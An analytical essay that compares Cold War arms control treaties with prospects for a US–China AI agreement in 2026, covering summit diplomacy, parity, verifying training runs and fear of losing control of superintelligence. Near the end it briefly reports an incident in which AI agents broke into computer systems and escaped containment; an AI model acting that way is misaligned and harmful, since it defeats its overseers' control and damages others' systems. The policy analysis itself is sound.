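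Danger can also bring rivals to negotiate, because they can benefit from reducing it without being friends. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), dangerous crises persuaded both superpowers that they needed to talk, and they set up a hotline in 1963. In June 1967, just after the Six-Day War had set their Middle Eastern partners against each other, they held a summit whose agenda included the American proposal that led to the ABM Treaty. In Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020), the superpowers also used arms control to counter challenges to their joint dominance, and both feared that such challenges could lead to war between them.

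Whether the talks themselves improve relations is a separate dispute. ISSF's *Roundtable 13 9* maintains that even critics had to admit that negotiations reduced suspicion. Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) replies that the process never had the power by itself to improve US–Soviet relations, and that adversaries used it to hold back the American weapons that troubled them most. Whoever is right, the INF agreement came before most of the thaw.

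### Uncertainty instead of trust

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* explains how rivals can reach agreements without friendship or trust. If a government is 90 per cent sure that its rival would cheat, it will not sign anything. Political upheaval on the other side, such as a change of leader, can make it less sure, even if it does not believe that the new leader is better than the last. If it now thinks the chance of cheating is about even, an agreement with heavy monitoring becomes worth the risk.

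The INF Treaty fits this account in several ways. On 10 September 1987, Reagan's advisers met in a Miami hotel and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. The first item on their list was how to verify the treaty. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's political troubles.

But Andropov and Chernenko were also new leaders, and neither's arrival led to a treaty. Vaynman claims only that upheaval makes agreement more likely on average, so these cases do not refute the theory. They do suggest that the sort of leader Gorbachev was mattered, and not just that he was new.

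### Three comparison treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 let each side build defences against long-range missiles at two sites, with up to 100 launchers at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. These defences were of doubtful value. Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, recounts that the American system survived a 1969 Senate vote only because the vice president broke a tie, and that the United States later closed its one site as not worth the cost. Each side could check compliance by satellite, so neither needed inspectors.

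So far this fits the low-value thesis, but the treaty also banned any future nationwide defence. Trachtenberg believes Moscow wanted to hold back American technology where the Soviets were behind. If he is right, Washington gave up something that might have become quite valuable. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration used the treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage together. The two governments signed it during détente, the easing of relations in the early 1970s.

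START I, signed in July 1991, limited weapons that both sides valued. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads, under the treaty's counting rules, on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. It also halved the warheads on the SS-18, a heavy Soviet missile that American planners thought could destroy their own missiles in a first strike. START I is therefore another counter-example to the simplest form of the thesis. It is weaker evidence against the claim about marginal value, because it left each side with thousands of warheads, and the second half of a large force usually adds less than the first. The thaw was also well advanced, since the Berlin Wall had fallen twenty months earlier. Woolf notes that the talks made no progress while American defence budgets were rising, and she credits political change at least as much as the American build-up.

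The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, banned an entire class of weapons and provided for inspections. Lamberth and Scharre's comparison of chemical and nuclear weapons makes this treaty the best evidence that rivals give up only weapons of little value. Washington and Moscow had large chemical stockpiles but could deter each other without them. Inspection was still a problem. In 1984 the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies opposed a Pentagon proposal for unimpeded access to government sites, because it would have given the Soviet Union the same access to American sites.

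### Has any deep agreement come without a thaw?

None of the three comparison treaties shows rivals giving up a valued weapon while relations were still bad. The Washington naval treaty limited very valuable ships, but its main signatories had recently fought on the same side in the First World War.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal comes closer to a deep agreement without a thaw, because Iran accepted strict limits on a programme it cared about while relations with Washington were hostile. Coe and Vaynman note that the deal allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They attribute this to the risk that inspectors would find targets for a future attack. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to destroy, and it was much weaker than the United States and under heavy sanctions. Between rivals of similar strength,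 the INF Treaty remains the closest example, although it followed a change of leadership in Moscow and some improvement in relations.

Failed negotiations are also evidence. In early 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept rather than technical findings. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, which most needed inspectors, but the two hostile governments had come fairly close to a much deeper agreement.

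Vaynman has counted about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, but these include terms imposed on defeated countries and agreements between states that were hardly rivals. Very few involve equal rivals giving up weapons they valued. Those few are not independent cases, since the INF Treaty, START I and the Chemical Weapons Convention all came out of the same political upheaval.

We can learn little from a handful of cases about how often hostile rivals can give up weapons they value. Suppose they had five independent chances and failed every time. If the true chance of success were 45 per cent, five failures in a row would still happen about 5 per cent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so by the usual statistical standard we could not rule out that rate. A single success is likewise very weak evidence of how often rivals could succeed again.

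## Does the US–Chinese rivalry over AI have the conditions that made the treaty possible?

In September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders called on President Trump to negotiate a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. "Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated a nuclear arms agreement in the 1980s," Sanders (2026) wrote, and Trump and Xi "must do the same" to keep AI under human control. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) had reported the same appeal six days earlier. Sanders wants a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything.

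Sanders did not name the INF Treaty, but it is the only treaty Reagan and Gorbachev signed that got rid of nuclear missiles. His proposal for one comprehensive agreement looks more like the package that failed at Reykjavik. Gorbachev got the INF Treaty by separating one class of missile from everything else. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, also thinks a sweeping agreement to slow AI is unlikely, but sees a possible opening for cooperation on the technology's most dangerous risks.

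Several American critics draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War. In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy argued that Beijing wants AI arms control because it is behind and because it intends to cheat, as Moscow did. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* advises Washington to talk but sign nothing. It cites the huge secret biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union built after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. That convention had no inspections, so the example is good evidence against a treaty that nobody can check. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed its missiles on schedule in front of American inspectors. Russia's later breach of that treaty, which began after the inspections had ended, is a better example for the critics.

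The precedent has a drawback in Beijing too. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a May opinion column in Townhall, recounts an exchange between the columnist and a Chinese counterpart. The columnist said that the superpowers took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination, and the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark is weak evidence about Chinese policy, but Chinese officials are unlikely to have forgotten that the Soviet Union, which destroyed more missiles under the INF Treaty than the United States did, ceased to exist four years after signing it.

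### The diplomacy of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again in December.

| Date | Place | On AI | On other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | Beijing | AI on the agenda | A "relationship of strategic stability" and a Board of Trade |
| 24–26 September | Washington | A dialogue on risks and a channel for reporting incidents | Faster work on military crisis communications |
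| 19 November | Shenzhen | Reported "minimum guardrails" and a pledge on military AI | A promise, with Putin, to discuss nuclear risks |
| Mid-December (planned) | Miami | Not yet known | Tariff cuts and the trade truce |

Shortly before the September visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) compares what the two governments announced afterwards. The American fact sheet described a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) The Chinese statement was vaguer, saying that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI"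 and that people must keep the technology under control.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating. Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the channel do not limit what either country can build and have no verification or enforcement. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

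In Shenzhen the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), though a financial news site is a weak source for a diplomatic agreement. Bessent gave a more definite account the next day, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he said at one point that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

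The broad version of the pledge would cover a drone choosing its own target, while the narrow one would mostly cover orders that generals already expect to give personally. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the pledge would work. Either version goes further than the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

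Trump and Xi disagreed openly about global AI rules. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi wanted the two countries to tackle AI security risks together (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

On the day they met, a new American restriction on AI chips took effect. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting such chips abroad because they could not import them. The Washington Sun reported that by 3 December Congress was considering even stricter controls.

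### Is this a thaw?

In some ways US–Chinese relations look warmer than US–Soviet relations did in early 1987, when Reagan and Gorbachev had met twice in two years. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him that the two countries would never have a problem while both men were in charge.

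The same article calls this a "fragile rapprochement". The trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal to test it. Both governments spoke of strategic stability after the May summit, but Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* finds that they meant different things by it. Washington promoted the summit's deals, while Beijing promoted a doctrine. In November a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy led the head of Nvidia, the American chip company, to resign. Spy scandals also troubled US–Soviet relations in April 1987, the month Moscow gave up the SS-23, so such a scandal alone does not rule out an agreement.

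The larger difference from 1987 is that neither leader has made a major concession on AI. By the end of April 1987, Gorbachev had stopped asking for compensation for British and French missiles, accepted inspections on Soviet soil and agreed to scrap a missile his generals wanted to keep. Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins". In its latest five-year plan, China aims to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Bessent praises the military pledge, but he also says that American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

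The nuclear talks in Shenzhen went no further. According to Renshaw and Hunnicutt, Putin said the three leaders' joint declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that this gap gives Beijing less reason to accept limits.

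China resists nuclear limits but asks for cooperation on AI, though it is behind the United States in both. This is probably because a nuclear agreement could bind it to a smaller arsenal, while AI rules might slow the United States. Beijing's interest in AI safety could be sincere and still serve this purpose.

Relations have therefore improved in tone, but neither country's goals have changed much. The INF Treaty did not require a full thaw, but it did require a leader who wanted better relations and would make concessions to get them. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have such a leader on AI.

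### What would each side give up?

Lonergan lists intelligence analysis, targeting, command and steering uncrewed weapons among AI's military uses. Unlike the SS-20 missile, AI also earns money. A company could use a model to write business software while an army used the same model to plan an attack, so a limit aimed at the army might hurt the company. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, describes the leading laboratories as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. In September, several of their heads called for a slower pace, but no laboratory wants to slow down alone after spending so much.

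The United States and the Soviet Union could give up their INF missiles partly because they kept thousands of long-range warheads. Whether the United States and China would have a similar fallback under an AI agreement depends on what they agreed to limit.

| Possible limit | What each side gives up | What it keeps | What the other side must check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice of AI incidents | Some secrecy | All its AI | Whether the rival has hidden an incident |
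| Human approval of major military operations | Some speed in a crisis | The same weapons, under human command | Software and orders inside military headquarters |
| Notice of large training runs | Surprise | The resulting models | Chips, electricity use and computer logs |
| A cap on training runs | More capable models | Existing models | The same records, at every large data centre |
| A ban on superintelligence | The chance of a decisive lead | Existing models and nuclear weapons | What the rival's most capable models can do |

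(A training run is the weeks or months of computation in which a model learns from data.)

Requiring incident notices and human approval would take little from either side, so both could easily accept it. This fits the thesis that rivals limit only what they value little. A cap or a ban would take away something both governments value highly. Each would still have its existing models and its nuclear deterrent, which may seem like the insurance that the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1987.

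That insurance is weaker if the other side cheats. A few dozen hidden SS-20s would have violated the INF Treaty without giving Moscow a decisive advantage, because American long-range missiles could still have deterred their use. A secret superintelligence might find ways around the weapons meant to deter it. As an invented example, a 10 per cent chance of undetected cheating that does 10 units of harm has an expected harm of 1 unit. If the cheating would do 100 units of harm, inspectors must reduce the chance to 1 per cent to keep the expected harm the same.

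One of the main points in dispute is how much harm cheating would do. If the follower can always catch up within a year, a country that cheated would gain only months, and ordinary deterrence would probably protect its rival in the meantime. But if the first country to build superintelligence could keep its rivals from ever catching up, almost no level of monitoring would feel sufficient.

### Does a deal need parity?

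Mahmood's article repeats, in places nearly word for word, Chris McGuire's argument that past arms control worked only between equals. McGuire made it in *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published on 24 September 2026. He had led policy on US–Chinese AI relations in the Biden White House and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia.

In McGuire's account, American laboratories are six months to a year ahead, and China still believes it can overtake them. Both countries treat leadership in AI as a matter of survival and put reducing its risks second. He finds no case in which two states of unequal strength agreed to regulate a critical technology in a way that sacrificed the leader's overall advantage. He also finds none in which the trailing state accepted limits on its own development before deciding it had lost the race.

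SALT II, START and New START set equal limits for the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. SALT I let the Soviet Union keep more missiles but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, where the United States led. McGuire concludes that the United States should first convince China that it cannot catch up in AI. Mahmood adds that American policymakers want to extend the US lead to as much as two years before negotiating.

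The INF Treaty is an awkward case for this argument, as McGuire recognises. He says that the treaty heavily favoured the United States and that Gorbachev accepted it because he believed his country could not afford to keep racing. Gorbachev's warnings to the Politburo partly support this explanation, but the treaty saved little money, and many of his officers thought it worthwhile because it removed the Pershing II. Soviet leaders could want that missile removed without believing they had lost the Cold War.

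The Soviet Union also began with more than twice as many INF missiles as the United States, and the two reached parity in these weapons only by eliminating them all. McGuire could fairly answer that the superpowers were roughly equal in overall nuclear strength, which made losing one class of weapon easier to accept.

An equal result is harder to design for AI. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead. If both countries freeze their AI at its current level, the gap becomes permanent, and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to stay in second place. If they set a common ceiling at the current American level, China reaches it about nine months later, erasing the American lead. A ban on superintelligence comes closest to the INF formula, because neither side would have to scrap an existing system, but the United States would still give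 up its better chance of building superintelligence first.

NATO's missile deployments give some support for building up before bargaining. Moscow made no serious concessions while it thought protest might keep the Pershing IIs out, but it made concessions after they arrived. However, NATO had offered from the start to trade its missiles away. McGuire, by contrast, wants an agreement that preserves the American lead, so China would give something up without the US giving up that lead in return.

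Washington's restrictions on chips are a closer match for the Pershing II, since they hurt China and Washington can lift them. Salib suggests threatening to throttle trade to bring about a mutual deal. This could work, but the threat may weaken over time. AsiaOne quotes Bessent on a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, as Chinese companies try to build their own. Bessent thinks those companies are many years behind. If he is wrong, the restrictions will soon be worth little in a negotiation.

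A threat can also make the other side less willing to negotiate. When the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks and stayed away for over a year. A Chinese government that expected to lose permanently might turn to smuggling, theft or sabotage before it considered signing an agreement. The treaty also came eight years after NATO's dual-track decision, and eight years is a very long time in AI.

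### What could inspectors count?

INF inspectors counted missiles and launchers. Most ideas for an AI agreement start with chips, because a large training run needs thousands of them in one place or closely connected. Daley considers such a run reasonably visible. It takes power, cooling and networking equipment, and the chips come from a concentrated supply chain.

A rough calculation gives the scale. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations lasting 90 days would then need

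10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips.

They would draw some 45 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. A government would struggle to hide such a site from satellites or from anyone with access to the electricity records, though it could pass the site off as an ordinary data centre.

A treaty requiring notice of training runs above 10²⁶ operations would not have covered most of the Claude models that the American AI company Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic trained those models with fewer operations, and some of them advanced the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years.

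The problem gets worse with time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 5,400 in a year and 900 in two. An SS-20 stayed the same size for as long as the treaty lasted, but negotiators of an AI agreement would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each time it would cover more ordinary commercial work.

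Counting chips would still be useful. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a country's total stock of chips would indicate something about its capacity even if no single training run crossed a threshold. But Daley points out that models can also gain abilities after training, by doing more computation each time they answer. A monitor who watched only training runs would miss those gains.

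The INF Treaty began with each side listing every missile and its location. Mahmood puts China's own production of AI computing power at about 4 per cent of America's and writes that most of the computing power China uses comes from American chips that are smuggled or accessed remotely. To list its chips honestly, China would therefore have to admit to using smuggled ones, and it would probably want an amnesty before handing over the list. Many of the chips it uses remotely are in other countries, whose governments would have to let inspectors in.

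Destruction would also be harder to verify. A Soviet crew could blow up an SS-20 and show the Americans the pieces. A trained model is a set of files that can be copied in secret, so deleting one copy doesn't show that the others are gone. The INF negotiators avoided having to check warheads, the hardest object to verify, by counting missiles and letting each side keep its warheads. Inspectors could still see that the missiles were gone, but a copied model can run on chips that its owner legally keeps for other work.

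### Daley's three warnings

Daley imagines a modest agreement to show what verification would involve. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size, and neither could carry one out undeclared and unmonitored. Both could keep developing AI with less fear of being surprised. He expects this to appeal to governments that think any lead will be short, but a leader who hoped for a lasting monopoly would have little reason to join.

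He warns that a monitor cannot easily confirm compliance without learning secrets. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, and it is severe for data centres because the same machines may do commercial, intelligence and military work. A monitor that checks how the chips are connected and used might learn how fast a country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. The Hercules company could fence off its old Pershing buildings from its other rocket work in Utah, but the uses of a chip cannot be physically separated when it trains a chatbot in the morning and analyses satellite pictures in the afternoon.

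He also warns that better monitoring technology enables better spying. A series of harmless-looking reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if the rival combined them with data on power use, hiring and publications. The rival can also store the reports and analyse them years later with more capable AI, so a government deciding what to share has to guess what future systems could extract from it.

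Daley's remaining warning draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Instruments can show how large a hidden test would have to be to be detected, but politicians decide how much doubt to accept. During the test-ban debates, opponents stressed that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method could work, but how hard it was depended on geology and construction, and each side of the debate chose the assumptions that suited it. Daley expects similar arguments over what size of secret training run inspectors should be able to detect.

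These problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying limits access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of an agreement in the other country cite that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. A more powerful monitoring tool can therefore make agreement less likely.

Daley proposes several ways to slow this cycle:

- *Filterability.* The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to verify what the system collected and kept.
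- *Testing the doubts.* A panel that both sides trust should try out possible ways of cheating under agreed conditions and publish how likely each is to work, without publishing instructions.
- *Joint trials before negotiations.* Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing methods that later went into the verification system for the nuclear test ban. AI would need much shorter cycles.
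- *Checks during training.* Inspectors who find a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model have found it too late, so Daley wants continuous records, quick challenges and penalties agreed in advance.

The neutron detectors at Soviet missile bases were a simple example of filterability, because they could distinguish one warhead from three without revealing how either was built. A chip might similarly use cryptography to prove how much computation it had done without disclosing the work. Daley cites early research that measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says it is still conjecture whether such methods would hold up against a hostile state. The INF detectors worked because the SS-20 and SS-25 differed in a physical property that was easy to measure, and permitted and forbidden AI work may not differ in any such way.

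Daley's remedies could make an agreement easier to accept, but they would not give Washington or Beijing a reason to seek one.

### Could fear of losing control take the place of a thaw?

The best case for an agreement starts with a reason that Gorbachev did not have. He feared American missiles, but he did not expect to lose control of his own SS-20s. A government building very advanced AI has to worry about its own systems as well as its rival's. If neither country could control a superintelligence, neither would gain by building one first.

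This also reduces the temptation to cheat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret superintelligence is worth 20 to a government that keeps control of it and costs 40 to one that loses control. If the chance of losing control is one in three, the expected gain is zero:

(2/3 × 20) − (1/3 × 40) = 0

Above that level of risk, a purely self-interested government would not want the system even if inspectors could never find it, so the agreement would need far less monitoring than McGuire or Daley suppose.

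Officials on both sides voice some of this fear. The Townhall column reports that Bessent named "runaway AI" as one of two risks that demanded the leaders' attention, and China insisted on human control in its official statement in September. According to Mahmood, China's spy chief has called AI a serious threat to Communist Party rule. In Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a participant in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts describes shared concerns, including loss of control.

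But for fear of AI to restrain both governments, each has to fear its own AI, and it may trust its own engineers more than its rival's. A government that puts the risk from its own AI at 5 per cent and the risk from its rival's at 50 has a strong reason to race. Both sides in the Cold War feared nuclear war for decades before the INF Treaty. That fear helped to bring about a hotline and limits on nuclear testing, but Soviet leaders before Gorbachev kept deploying SS-20s.

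An alarming accident might change minds. Mahmood traces the laboratories' September appeal partly to an incident in which AI agents broke into computer systems and escaped containment. Chernobyl is a reason to be cautious about crediting accidents with such changes, because Gorbachev had already announced his policy when it happened.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that a deal on pacing AI requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. The INF record partly supports this. In 1987 each side still regarded the other as a dangerous competitor, and inspections provided much of the assurance that trust might have provided. If inspections of AI turn out to be weak, an agreement will have to rely more on self-interest. Self-interest could sustain a deal on a system both governments fear, but it is much less likely to sustain one on the profitable and militarily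 useful models that come before it.

Smaller agreements require less of each side. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, considers military AI the most tractable subject because even fierce rivals share an interest in avoiding unintended escalation. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use a long-running series of US–Chinese talks on safety at sea as their model. They find that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides get something useful from them.

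Even this may be optimistic. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, ask why Beijing ignores Washington's existing crisis line. Chinese officials have long worried that safety arrangements encourage American forces to take more risks near China, as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver. They could see an AI incident channel the same way, and it would be of little use if they didn't answer it.

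Modest measures helped make the INF Treaty possible. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 removed no weapons, but in it Moscow first accepted foreign inspectors at military exercises on its soil. The incident channel does not require Washington or Beijing to admit inspectors. A closer parallel to Stockholm would be an agreement to let a few foreign experts check one declared training run in each country.
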